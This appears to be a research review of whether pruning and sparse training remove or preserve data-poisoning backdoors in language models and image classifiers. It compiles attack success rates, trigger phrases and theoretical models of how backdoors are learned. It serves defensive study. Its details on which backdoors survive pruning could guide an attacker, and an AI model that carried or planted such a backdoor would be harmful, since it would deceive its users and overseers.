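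The benchmark's figures suggest that this happened. Before pruning, the strongest sentiment backdoors had an ASR of 71% to 85% at four of the six model sizes, but only 5% and 8% at the other two. If pruning had raised the four working backdoors to 100% and left the other two unchanged, the average would be 69%. The actual average was 81%, so pruning must also have raised the rate in models where the backdoor had never worked. This calculation weights each model size equally, which the actual average may not do. Still, broken text is a more plausible explanation for the rise than a backdoor that gets stronger as more of the model is pruned.

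### Pruning that leaves the model usable

Engineers who prune a language model for deployment would stop well before its MMLU score reached 0.30. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide to their situation. It tested Wanda on backdoored copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing four of every eight neighbouring weights and using Wikipedia as calibration text. Perplexity rose from 7–8 to 11–12, so the models got worse but did not collapse.

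The experiments covered two backdoor goals with five trigger designs each, built from the phrases "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". When the trigger was meant to make the model refuse ordinary requests, pruning reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 84% to 27%. The remaining ASR ranged from 3.5% for the year trigger to 48.5% for a design that used all three phrases at once. When the trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, average ASR after pruning was 86%.

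Pruning did not lower the ASR in this second result, since the paper's ASR for harmful requests before pruning averages 84%. The benchmark's table of defences suggests a fall from 96%, but its "no defence" figures for harmful requests are identical to the paper's figures for a different attack, which makes the model misclassify the sentiment of a text.

Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal message is easier to disrupt because it is always the same output, while harmful requests have many possible answers. Alternatively, pruning may have weakened the models' own refusals. Before pruning, these models complied with 27% to 38% of harmful requests without a trigger. If that share rose after pruning, ASR could stay at 86% even though the trigger mattered less. The paper doesn't report the untriggered rate after pruning, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.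 The 27% left for the refusal backdoor is easier to trust, because the models refused fewer than 3% of ordinary requests without a trigger before pruning, and damage from pruning alone seems unlikely to cause so many refusals.

These results conflict with the idea that refusal-suppression backdoors are especially easy to prune away. In *ToxScreen*, these backdoors lost at least half of their ASR at 50% sparsity, but here they lost none. The models, attacks and judges all differ, and so does how much pruning damaged the model. An attack that needs a competent harmful answer should work better if the pruned model can still write one.

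More recent models give a similar result, with pruning making almost no difference to ASR. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on school mathematics problems, with 5% of the data poisoned to make the models comply with harmful requests, then pruned them as a baseline for their own defence. Averaged over five attacks, ASR went from 76.8% to 80.2% on Llama-3-8B, from 73.7% to 75.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.2% to 75.8% on Mistral-7B. The reported ASRs are consistent with 99 test prompts per attack, so these changes amount to only a few prompts each. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by less than two percentage points in every case.

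Results for magnitude pruning are more mixed. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline on models they had fine-tuned with 500 poisoned instructions. They removed 35% of the weights in two Llama models and 65% in Mistral-7B. The table shows averages over five trigger designs. Helpfulness is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots.

| Model and backdoor | Sparsity | ASR before | ASR after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
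|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 35% | 33.2% | 14.6% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 35% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 35% | 57.2% | 54.5% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 35% | 90.1% | 66.6% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 65% | 53.3% | 17.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 65% | 85.3% | 58.1% | 5.2 | 2.8 |

(The paper prints 92.1% as the initial average for refusal in Llama-2-7B, but its five individual figures average 84.1%.)

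Individual attacks varied widely around these averages. On Llama-2-13B, three of the five refusal backdoors were as strong after pruning as before, with ASRs of 94%, 96% and 83%. A fourth fell from 93% to 60%, and the fifth, whose trigger was "Discussing OpenAI", fell from 91% to 1%. Almost any change to the model seems to have been enough to disable the fifth, since fine-tuning on 100 clean examples also reduced its ASR to 1% and rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced it to zero. But pruning raised the ASR of a sentiment backdoor with the same trigger, also in Llama-2-13B, from 82% to 89%.

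The three strong sentiment backdoors in that model started between 74% and 89% and ended between 81% and 89%. The two weak ones fell from 28% to 10% and from 13% to 5%. The average therefore slightly understates how durable the strong backdoors were, and those are the ones a developer should worry about most.

Results for code generation were also mixed. In CodeLlama-7B, pruning reduced the success rate of a backdoor that inserts an extra line into Python programs from 63% to 33%. In the 13B version, the rate barely changed, from 73% to 72%.

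*CROW* and *BackdoorLLM* report identical ASRs for the refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B before pruning. They share authors and probably used the same models. Magnitude pruning at 35% sparsity left an average ASR of 63%, and Wanda at 50% left 27%. Wanda would be expected to leave a lower ASR if it removes weights that only the trigger uses, but it was also tested at a higher sparsity. The two papers' results for other defences on these models also differ. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left an average ASR of 40% in one paper and 82% in the other, so the 36-point difference between the pruning results could come from how each team ran its experiments.

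*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* also included ordinary backdoored models as controls for its pruning-activated attack, some of them language models trained to answer questions about a passage. The controls kept a high attack success rate at every level of magnitude pruning tested. No comparable test of SparseGPT on an ordinary backdoor seems to exist.

### Small adapters and localized backdoors

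Most of these backdoors entered the model through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, whose output is equivalent to a slight change in those weights. Whether the backdoor survives magnitude pruning may therefore be partly a matter of chance. Suppose the adapter adds 0.01 to one weight of 0.5 and to another of 0.005. If an engineer merges the adapter into the model and then prunes by magnitude, the first change survives and the second disappears, although both contributed equally to the backdoor. Backdoor weights in an image classifier trained from scratch can grow large enough to escape pruning, but a small adapter added to a finished language model has less opportunity to produce such large weights.

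Some papers prune only the adapter. The pruning baseline in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) removes half of the adapter's weights, or about 0.15% of all the weights in the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also prunes half of the adapter. These results don't show how pruning half of the whole model would affect a backdoor.

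Experiments that look for a backdoor's location do suggest that some backdoors depend on a small part of the network:

- Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, identified the neurons most closely tied to a backdoor and removed them. Intervening on 0.1% of neurons cut ASR by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, which kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average.
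- *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled one attention head at a time in the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, by making the head attend equally to all earlier words. Disabling a single head lowered ASR by between 38% and 60%, depending on the trigger.

Pruning can miss a backdoor that depends on only a few neurons or heads. If it depends on one head and an engineer removes half of the heads without regard to the backdoor, it has an even chance of surviving intact. Pruning should therefore remove some localized backdoors completely and leave others unaffected, while distributed ones should weaken gradually. Average attack success across many models can fall by half in either case. The uneven results for refusal in Llama-2-13B look more like those expected from localized backdoors, though five attacks are too few to establish this.

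The method used to choose which heads to remove also matters. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of removing the least informative heads without knowing the trigger, while monitoring accuracy. A gradient-based method worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while methods based on reinforcement learning and on Bayesian uncertainty worked better when it was a writing style. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell which method to use.

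### Do rarely used features survive?

A trigger detector should be inactive on nearly all text, so it would help to know whether rarely used features survive pruning. Borobia and colleagues studied this in three unpoisoned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using magnitude pruning and Wanda. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model before and after pruning. These auxiliary networks break a model's internal activity down into separate features. A feature from the original model counted as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match and pointed in nearly the same direction.

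Rare features survived pruning much better than common ones. When Gemma 3 1B was pruned by magnitude to 30% sparsity, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. When Llama 3.2 1B was pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity, the figures were 91.3% and 22.9%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features share many of their weights with other features, while rare ones rely on more specialized combinations that pruning is less likely to disrupt.

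If this applied to trigger detectors, it would help explain why some backdoors survive Wanda even though ordinary calibration text never activates them. But the study did not test backdoors. Its autoencoders were trained on educational web text, where a planted trigger would hardly ever appear, so they probably would not have represented a trigger detector.

The survival figures may also overstate how much pruning preserves. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same unpruned model from different random starts, fewer than 4% of the features matched. But 50% to 80% matched between lightly pruned and unpruned models, apparently because those comparisons used the same random start. Rare features receive fewer updates during training, so they may match because they stay closer to that shared start. The researchers, however, take the large gap as evidence that they were measuring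 a real effect of pruning.

Features that survive pruning aren't necessarily important to the model's predictions. Borobia and colleagues switched off individual features and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The 100 features that best survived pruning had about as much effect as the 100 that survived worst. A pruned model could therefore keep a recognizable trigger detector that no longer leads to the attacker's output.

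## Should fewer weights make a backdoor harder to learn?

In theory, fewer weights could make a backdoor harder to learn or make almost no difference. A backdoor needs spare capacity if it is an extra rule on top of the intended task, and removing weights reduces capacity. But if the trigger is just an easy pattern that many training examples share, a small network should learn it too, perhaps before most of its intended task. Researchers developed both ideas for dense networks or much simpler classifiers, so applying them to sparse networks is an inference.

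### Backdoors as spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined memorization capacity, which determines whether a backdoor attack is possible. They consider two classes, +1 and −1. Let h\* be the correct classifier and H the set of all classifiers that training could produce. For a network with a fixed mask, H would contain every function that some setting of the surviving weights can compute.

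The memorization capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, with the following property. For every way of assigning labels b₁ to bₖ to these sets, H contains a classifier that

- gives the label bᵢ to every input in Xᵢ, and
- agrees with h\* on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

The sets must therefore consist of inputs that almost never occur, such as photographs with a particular patch. Capacity is the number of such sets that the classifier can label arbitrarily without making mistakes on its intended task.

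Manoj and Blum proved that an attack exists if H can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs in this way. If H can't, no attack can meet their definition of success. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once. The proof assumes that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training data, including the poisoned examples.

A linear classifier with three inputs shows how this works. Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary between 0 and 1, x₃ is always 0 in ordinary data, and the correct label is the sign of x₁ − x₂. The attacker takes examples of class −1, sets x₃ to 1 and relabels them +1. The classifier

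sign(x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃)

fits everything. On ordinary data the last term is zero, so the answers are correct. With the trigger, the score is at least −1 + 2 = 1, so the answer is always +1. In general, if a linear classifier has d inputs and the data vary in only s dimensions, its capacity is at least d − s, which is 1 here.

Deleting the weight on x₃ makes this backdoor impossible. A mask fixed before training might delete it by chance, but magnitude pruning after training would remove it last, because it is the largest of the three weights (1, −1 and 2). A random mask is unlikely to block a larger trigger. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours covers 75 inputs, and a random mask that removes 90% of a linear classifier's weights would remove the weights on all 75 with a probability of 0.9⁷⁵, or about 0.04%.

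In another of their examples, capacity falls more gradually. The input is a number between 0 and 1, the correct label switches s times across this range, and the classifier can switch up to d times. Changing the label at one isolated point takes two extra switches, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If the correct label switches once, a classifier with seven switches has room for at least three backdoors, and one with three switches has room for at least one. With two switches, the formula doesn't guarantee any.

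If removing weights reduces a network's spare capacity, there should be a range of sparsity where the network still performs its task but can't learn the backdoor. This is the main prediction of the capacity view, but it has two weak points. Manoj and Blum caution that their result doesn't automatically extend to deep networks, because the statistical bounds behind it don't explain why such networks generalize. Their theory also assumes that a perfect classifier for the ordinary task is available. That assumption fails once pruning has lowered clean accuracy, so the theorem no longer predicts whether the task or the backdoor degrades first.

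The same theory also gives a reason why a smaller classifier might be easier to backdoor. The number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum prove sufficient doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Memorization capacity can never exceed the VC dimension. Removing weights can lower the VC dimension, and therefore the number of poisoned examples guaranteed to work, as long as some memorization capacity is left. But this number is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, so the true requirement may not change in the same way.

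### How quickly a classifier learns a backdoor

Having room for a backdoor is different from learning it readily. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured the second by introducing the poisoned examples gradually. They trained a classifier with weights w to minimise

L(clean data) + t × L(poisoned data) + λ‖w‖²,

where L is the loss, t rises from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small. At t = 0 the classifier ignores the poisoned examples, and at t = 1 it treats them like any others. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against t. Its steepness at the start gives the backdoor learning slope:

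θ = −(2/π) × arctan(dL/dt at t = 0).

The arctangent keeps the slope between −1 and 1. A derivative of 0 gives a slope of 0, which means the classifier doesn't begin to learn the backdoor. A derivative of −1 gives a slope of 0.5, −10 gives 0.94 and −100 gives 0.994.

Cinà and colleagues computed the slope for linear classifiers and for support vector machines with a curved boundary, using pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the training data poisoned. With some settings, clean accuracy was high and the attack mostly failed. For the classifiers with curved boundaries, these settings combined strong regularization with a smooth boundary. For the linear classifiers, Cinà and colleagues write in one sentence that these settings had weak regularization, but this is probably a mistake, because it contradicts their other results and their advice to regularize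 as much as possible.

These settings are the best evidence for the capacity view, because they show that a classifier can be flexible enough to learn its task but too rigid to learn the backdoor. Fewer settings had this property when the trigger was larger or more visible.

Regularization penalises large weights, whereas a pruning mask limits how many weights there are. Suppose a trigger consists of n inputs that each rise from 0 to 1, and together they must add 10 points to a linear classifier's score. The penalty is smallest when each input has a weight of 10/n, which adds n × (10/n)² = 100/n to it. This is 1.3 for the 75 inputs of a 5 by 5 patch and 0.33 for a patch twice as wide and high, so it makes sense that larger triggers are easier to learn under regularization.

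If a mask leaves only eight of the 75 inputs connected, the penalty rises to 12.5. Sparsity could therefore make a backdoor harder to learn when training penalises large weights. Without that penalty, the eight remaining weights can grow to compensate.

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two networks on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18.

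| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, ResNet-50 | Slope, ResNet-18 | Slope, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 0.9955 | 0.9965 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 0.9986 | 0.9992 |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 0.9955 | 0.9966 |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 0.9987 | 0.9992 |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every row. ResNet-18 had enough weights to learn it, since it reached 88% ASR when more of the data were poisoned, but at 5% poisoning it seems to have needed more examples than ResNet-50 did. The attack moves each image to the class after its true one, so its success depends partly on recognising the image. However, clean accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, which can't explain a 30-point gap in ASR.

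The slope is of little use for these networks. For ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, it is 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, although ASR is more than twice as high at one rate as at the other. All the slopes are so close to 1 that a sparse network would have to learn a backdoor far more slowly for the slope to change noticeably.

### Triggers as strong features

The opposing view starts from the argument by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that nothing about a trigger itself distinguishes it from a natural feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, without changing any labels, and the hat became a trigger for "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an unpoisoned classifier label the image "tennis ball". If they are right, there is no general reason for pruning to spare natural features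 and remove malicious ones. Whether a trigger survives pruning should depend on how useful it is in training and how many weights it takes to detect.

Khaddaj and colleagues defined a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the trained model. Let g(k) be the average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it. The output here is the margin by which the score for the image's given label exceeds the others. The strength is then

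s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

In one experiment, researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images with the attacker's chosen label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more images with the square a model had trained on, the higher its output for the attacker's label on other images with the square. The number of these training images didn't affect its output on ordinary images.

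They then assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in a poisoned dataset, and tested this with eight attacks on a small ResNet. In seven cases, a score based on feature strength ranked poisoned examples above clean ones at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, with 5% of the data poisoned, it did so 60.9% of the time. The models had already trained on so many triggered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the attack worked well. When the researchers trained the models on smaller random subsets, the figure rose to 99.3%.

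A feature's strength measures how few examples a network needs to learn it, not how many weights. A strong feature could still need many weights, so a pruned network won't necessarily keep the strongest feature and give up weak ones. Strength also depends on the network and the training method, so a trigger that is strong in a dense ResNet could be weaker in a sparse one. Running the same experiment on sparse networks would settle this, and a rough curve for g(k) would need fewer than 100,000 models.

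### How strong the trigger has to be

In Seddik and Seddik's single-unit model, an attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a stronger trigger, but the required increase in strength is smaller if the unit can learn a feature.

Let π be the poisoned fraction and α the strength of the trigger. In the linear model, poisoning tilts the classifier towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. At test time, the trigger moves an input a distance α in that same direction, which changes its score by an amount proportional to πα². To keep the effect constant, α must be proportional to π^(−1/2), so reducing π by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times as strong.

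With feature learning, the poisoned examples add a squared term to the classifier, with size proportional to πα². The term's response to a triggered input contributes another factor of α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴. To keep this effect constant, α must be proportional to π^(−1/4), so the same 100-fold reduction in π requires a trigger 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times as strong.

Feature learning can raise ASR substantially. In a test on random points with the same average and spread as images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, ASR was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it, with π at 1% and α at 1. Seddik and Seddik also compared a neural network that could learn features with one whose features stayed nearly fixed, and the first needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate.

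These laws don't include the number of weights, so they give no direct prediction about sparsity. The most relevant part is an extension to units whose learned feature only partly matches the trigger, where the trigger strength required by the squared term is inversely proportional to the match. Suppose the trigger is spread evenly over many inputs with equal, independent noise, and a random mask leaves the unit connected to a tenth of them. The best possible match is then √0.1, or about 0.32, of the maximum, so the attacker needs a trigger up to 3.2 times as strong. By this estimate, 90% sparsity raises the required trigger strength about as much as cutting the number of poisoned examples to a hundredth.

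At a poisoning rate of 1%, a match of 0.32 is also roughly where the squared term no longer has an advantage over the linear one. A single unit would therefore lose most of the advantage of feature learning at around 90% sparsity. A whole network might not, because its many units together could still detect most of the trigger. Training also tends to strengthen useful connections, and pruning methods based on the weights would keep those.

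An attacker may not be able to make up for sparsity just by strengthening the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analysed regularized linear classifiers and found that attack success rises with the strength of the trigger used in training up to a point, then declines. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same general pattern.

### Memorized labels and shared patterns

The capacity view sounds most convincing when the poisoned examples are treated as mistakes that the network has to memorize. Sparse networks do lose the ability to memorize wrong labels. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, gave 20%, 40% or 80% of the training examples wrong labels and then pruned networks by iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding. As sparsity rose, the networks went through four phases:

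1. At low sparsity, a network performed about as well as the dense one and still fitted the wrong labels.
2. Near the point where it could no longer fit all the training data, accuracy on test images got worse.
3. At higher sparsity, generally above 90%, test accuracy recovered, often well beyond that of the dense network, because the network was fitting fewer of the wrong labels.
4. At extreme sparsity, accuracy on both training and test images collapsed.

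He and colleagues then restored the deleted weights of a network from the third phase, starting them at zero, and continued training. The network soon overfitted severely. This is good evidence that sparsity itself had been preventing it from memorizing the labels. The pattern also appeared with random pruning, so it doesn't depend on carefully choosing which weights to remove.

A network should lose random wrong labels in the third phase, while it is still useful, because they have nothing in common and each one is a separate exception. This reasoning doesn't apply to a backdoor, because the labels in a backdoor attack follow one rule.

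By a rough count, a network needs to store less information to learn a backdoor patch than to memorize random wrong labels. Suppose someone relabels 500 random CIFAR-10 images as cars without adding a patch. To reproduce those labels, a network has to store which 500 of the 50,000 images are affected, which takes about 4,000 bits. If those images all carry the same patch, the network only needs to store what the patch looks like, and an exact copy takes 600 bits (75 values at 8 bits each). If the attacker poisons 5,000 images, the list grows to more than 20,000 bits, while the patch still takes 600.

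*Mithridates* (2023) points out that a backdoor generalizes to new inputs, unlike attacks that only make a model memorize particular training data. Merely memorizing 500 relabelled images would not lead a network to classify a new photograph with the patch as a car.

Later work looked for the parts of a network that memorize. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used a training method that directs memorization of individual examples to chosen neurons. Dropping those neurons sharply reduced accuracy on mislabelled training examples but had little effect on clean and unseen ones. Ordinary dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, still let the network fit the wrong labels at the same level of sparsity, so having fewer active neurons did not by itself prevent memorization. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studied how memorization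 separates from generalization in small networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. It ranked neurons by importance and attributed the general rule to the high-scoring ones and the noise to the low-scoring ones.

A trigger detector would probably fall on the generalizing side of such a division, because one detector applies to hundreds of training examples. This is an inference, since these studies used wrong labels without a trigger. It also depends on the attacker reusing the same trigger. With a different trigger for every image, the backdoor would be more like a list of exceptions, and a sparse network might fail to learn it.

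### Counting the weights

A 5 by 5 colour patch has 75 values, so a single unit that compares an image with the whole patch needs 75 weights. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights in its usual CIFAR-10 form, while ResNet-20 has more layers but only about 274,000 weights. The next table shows what share of a sparse network's weights those 75 would take up.

| Network | Sparsity | Weights left | Share needed for 75 weights |
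|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 1.1 million | 0.007% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 112,000 | 0.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 27,400 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 99% | 2,740 | 3% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.95% | 137 | 55% |

At the sparsity a developer is likely to use, a patch detector takes up a negligible part of the network. Even ResNet-20 at 99% sparsity has plenty of room for one. A full detector would seriously reduce the weights left for everything else only in the last row, where the network is as sparse as a Trojan ticket.

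The count of 75 could be too high, since a detector can often recognise a patch from a few distinctive pixels. It could also be too low. Each filter in these networks covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so recognising the whole patch takes at least two layers, and more weights have to carry the result to the output. ResNet-20 also averages each feature over 64 positions before its final layer. This divides the signal by 64 if a detector responds at only one position, so the response must be strong to change the answer.

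If a network with a million weights failed to learn a patch backdoor, the reason would probably not be that it had too few weights. Training might have failed to find the right values for them, or a random mask might have cut every useful path from the patch to the output.

### Model size is not sparsity

The largest experiment on model size and poisoning found that size made little difference. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained 72 language models from scratch, with three random seeds per setting. The trigger was meant to make a model produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

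The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 already makes text noticeably worse. The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

All the models in this experiment were dense, and the smallest had 600 million weights, far more than any simple trigger detector needs. The experiment would not have detected a drop in susceptibility that occurs only when weights become scarce, so it is not evidence that a sparse network is as easy to backdoor as a dense one.

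The larger models also trained on more clean text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which should help the attacker, while extra clean text could dilute the poison. The two effects may have cancelled out. When the researchers trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, the attack worked about equally well. That suggests dilution was weak, but the test covered only a fourfold range of data, compared with a more than twentyfold range between the smallest and largest models. Pruning a network for a given task would change the number of weights without changing the data.

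A large sparse model differs from a small dense one even when both have the same number of weights. A 13-billion-parameter model at 95% sparsity keeps 650 million weights, close to the size of the smallest model tested. But it still has the layers and units of the large model, with far fewer connections between them. It may also have been trained as a dense model before pruning.

Seddik and Seddik's explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents is only partial. The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. With feature learning, their law predicts that the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong (22^(1/4)) to have the same effect, compared with 4.7 times in the linear model. In the experiment, the trigger worked just as well in the larger models without being any stronger.

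### Predictions for sparse networks

Each theory needs at least one extra assumption before it predicts anything about pruning.

| Theory | Prediction as sparsity rises | The inferred step |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization capacity | ASR falls while clean accuracy is still high | Removing weights uses up spare capacity before it harms the task |
| Backdoor learning slope | The network learns the backdoor more slowly, and weak triggers fail first | A mask limits a network in the same way as regularization |
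| Strong features | ASR stays high at least as long as clean accuracy | A feature that needs few examples also needs few weights |
| Trigger-budget laws | The attacker needs a stronger trigger or more poisoned examples | A mask reduces how well learned features can match the trigger |

The capacity and strong-feature predictions conflict most directly when a network has too few weights for both the task and the backdoor. Training reduces total error, so the outcome should depend on how much error each use of the weights removes. For example, a trigger detector might need 75 weights that could otherwise correct 100 ordinary images. If the training set contains 500 triggered images, the detector corrects up to 500 examples, and the network does better by learning the backdoor. If it contains only 50, the network does better by using those weights for the ordinary task.

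Both predictions could therefore be right at different poisoning rates. A sparse network might learn a backdoor from many poisoned images but not from very few, even if a dense network of the same design learned it in both cases. To test this, researchers would need to vary sparsity and the number of poisoned images together. They should also train the same sparse networks on the same relabelled images without the patch. If the networks learn the backdoor with the patch but can't fit the same labels without it, they have lost the capacity to memorize exceptions.

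## Do networks trained sparse from the start learn backdoors?

Networks trained sparse from the start probably learn backdoors, at least when 75% of their weights are missing, but researchers have barely tested this. The closest thing to a direct test is a side result in a paper about a defence. In that test, a network with this sparsity gave the attacker's answer on 49% of triggered images in one setting and 85% in another.

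Poisoned training data always affect the weights of a network that starts sparse and, with some training methods, can also affect the mask.

### Masks fixed before training

The simplest method removes weights at random and trains the rest. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed choosing the mask with the help of a few training examples. They imagine a switch cⱼ on every connection, set to 1 for on and 0 for off, and ask how quickly the loss L would change if the switch began to turn off. The connection contributes cⱼ × wⱼ to the network, so at cⱼ = 1 the answer is

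|∂L/∂cⱼ| = |wⱼ × ∂L/∂wⱼ|,

the size of the weight times its gradient. The method then takes four steps.

1. Give the dense network random starting weights.
2. Run one batch of training examples (128 for CIFAR-10) and compute the score of every connection.
3. Keep the highest-scoring connections and remove the rest.
4. Train the remaining weights as usual, without changing the mask again.

SNIP would score a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 at 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.8 at 0.08. It would therefore keep the smaller weight, whereas magnitude pruning would keep the larger one.

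The batch in step 2 comes from the training set, so it may contain triggered images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch of 128 contains about 1.3 on average, and none about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). An untrained network gets almost every image wrong, so a triggered image should affect the scores about as much as any other. Poisoning therefore probably changes a SNIP mask very little, and the network would have to learn the backdoor mainly during the training in step 4.

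A related method, GraSP, also fixes the mask before training. *Single-Shot Pruning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that SNIP can leave some layers so sparse that signals hardly get through. GraSP tries to avoid this by preserving the gradients that training will need, instead of the loss.

### Masks that change during training

*Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu et al., 2017) introduced Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which starts from a random sparse mask. At regular intervals, SET drops the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections at random.

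RigL, introduced in *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019), adds the missing connections with the largest gradients each time it revises the mask. These connections start at zero, so adding them doesn't immediately change the network's output. In most of the experiments, RigL revised the mask every 100 training steps. It replaced 30% of the active connections at first and gradually fewer later, and stopped revising about three quarters of the way through training.

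Ordinary accuracy depends heavily on the sparse training method. On ImageNet, a dense ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy. At 90% sparsity, a fixed random mask reached 65.8%, SNIP 67.2%, SET 69.6% and RigL 72.0%. Training RigL for five times as long raised its accuracy to 75.7%. On a poisoned dataset, the longer run would also give the network five times as many exposures to each triggered image.

Poisoned data can enter these methods at different points.

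| Method | Initial mask | Dropping | Regrowth | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | No | None | None | Yes |
| SNIP | Yes, through one batch | None | None | Yes |
| SET | No | Yes, through weight sizes | No, random | Yes |
| RigL | No | Yes, through weight sizes | Yes, through gradients | Yes |

SET adds connections without using the data, but training on poisoned data affects which of them survive. SET drops only the smallest weights, so a new connection that helps to detect the trigger will tend to survive because its weight will tend to grow. There are also many chances to add such a connection. On CIFAR-10, Evci and colleagues' schedule allows about 750 revisions, which at 90% sparsity is enough to try every possible connection about 11 times on average.

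RigL could find a missing trigger detector more directly. Suppose a batch has 99 clean images, each of which the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence, and one image of a dog with a patch, labeled "car", to which the network gives a 1% probability of being a car. With the usual loss function, each image affects the gradient in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. The clean images have errors of 0.01 each, or 0.99 in total, and the triggered image has an error of 0.99, so it affects the gradient as much as all the clean images together. The largest gradients may well be on missing connections that would help detect the patch, and RigL would add them.

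If this is right, RigL should tend to change a mask that happens to block the backdoor so that the network can learn it, while a fixed mask would keep it blocked. No one seems to have tested this on a single network trained on poisoned data.

### Tests on poisoned data

Literature searches found no study devoted to whether networks trained sparse from the start learn backdoors. The searches paired "backdoor", "trojan" or "poisoning" with each of SNIP, GraSP, SET, RigL and SynFlow (which chooses a fixed mask without using any data). Searches for dynamic sparse training, pruning at initialization and weight-sparse transformers also found none. The available evidence is a few results in papers on other topics.

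In the SNIP comparison by Chen and colleagues, extremely sparse networks had a high attack success rate (ASR) but almost no clean accuracy, so they may have been predicting the attacker's class for nearly every input, whether or not it contained the trigger.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, included a dense control, though their networks weren't sparse from the start. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise attributes such as "smiling" in photographs of celebrities. Before training, they put a small yellow square on 95% of the smiling faces and 5% of the others, or turned those photographs grey. In the test set, half the photographs had the mark whether or not the person was smiling. They then measured bias amplification:

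(share of predicted smiles that have the mark) − (share of real smiles that have the mark).

If 80% of the faces that the network classifies as smiling have the square, but only 50% of the faces that are actually smiling do, bias amplification is 0.3. It rose substantially in all the networks, dense and sparse. Between 80% and 99.5% sparsity, it rose slightly further for some attributes, such as smiling and big noses. So sparse networks relied on the square at least about as much as dense ones did.

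But the standard procedure in this study removes weights gradually after the tenth epoch, so a network could learn the mark while it was still dense. The mark was also far more common than a typical trigger, and all the labels were correct, so it was closer to a misleading pattern in the data than to a backdoor from 1% poisoning.

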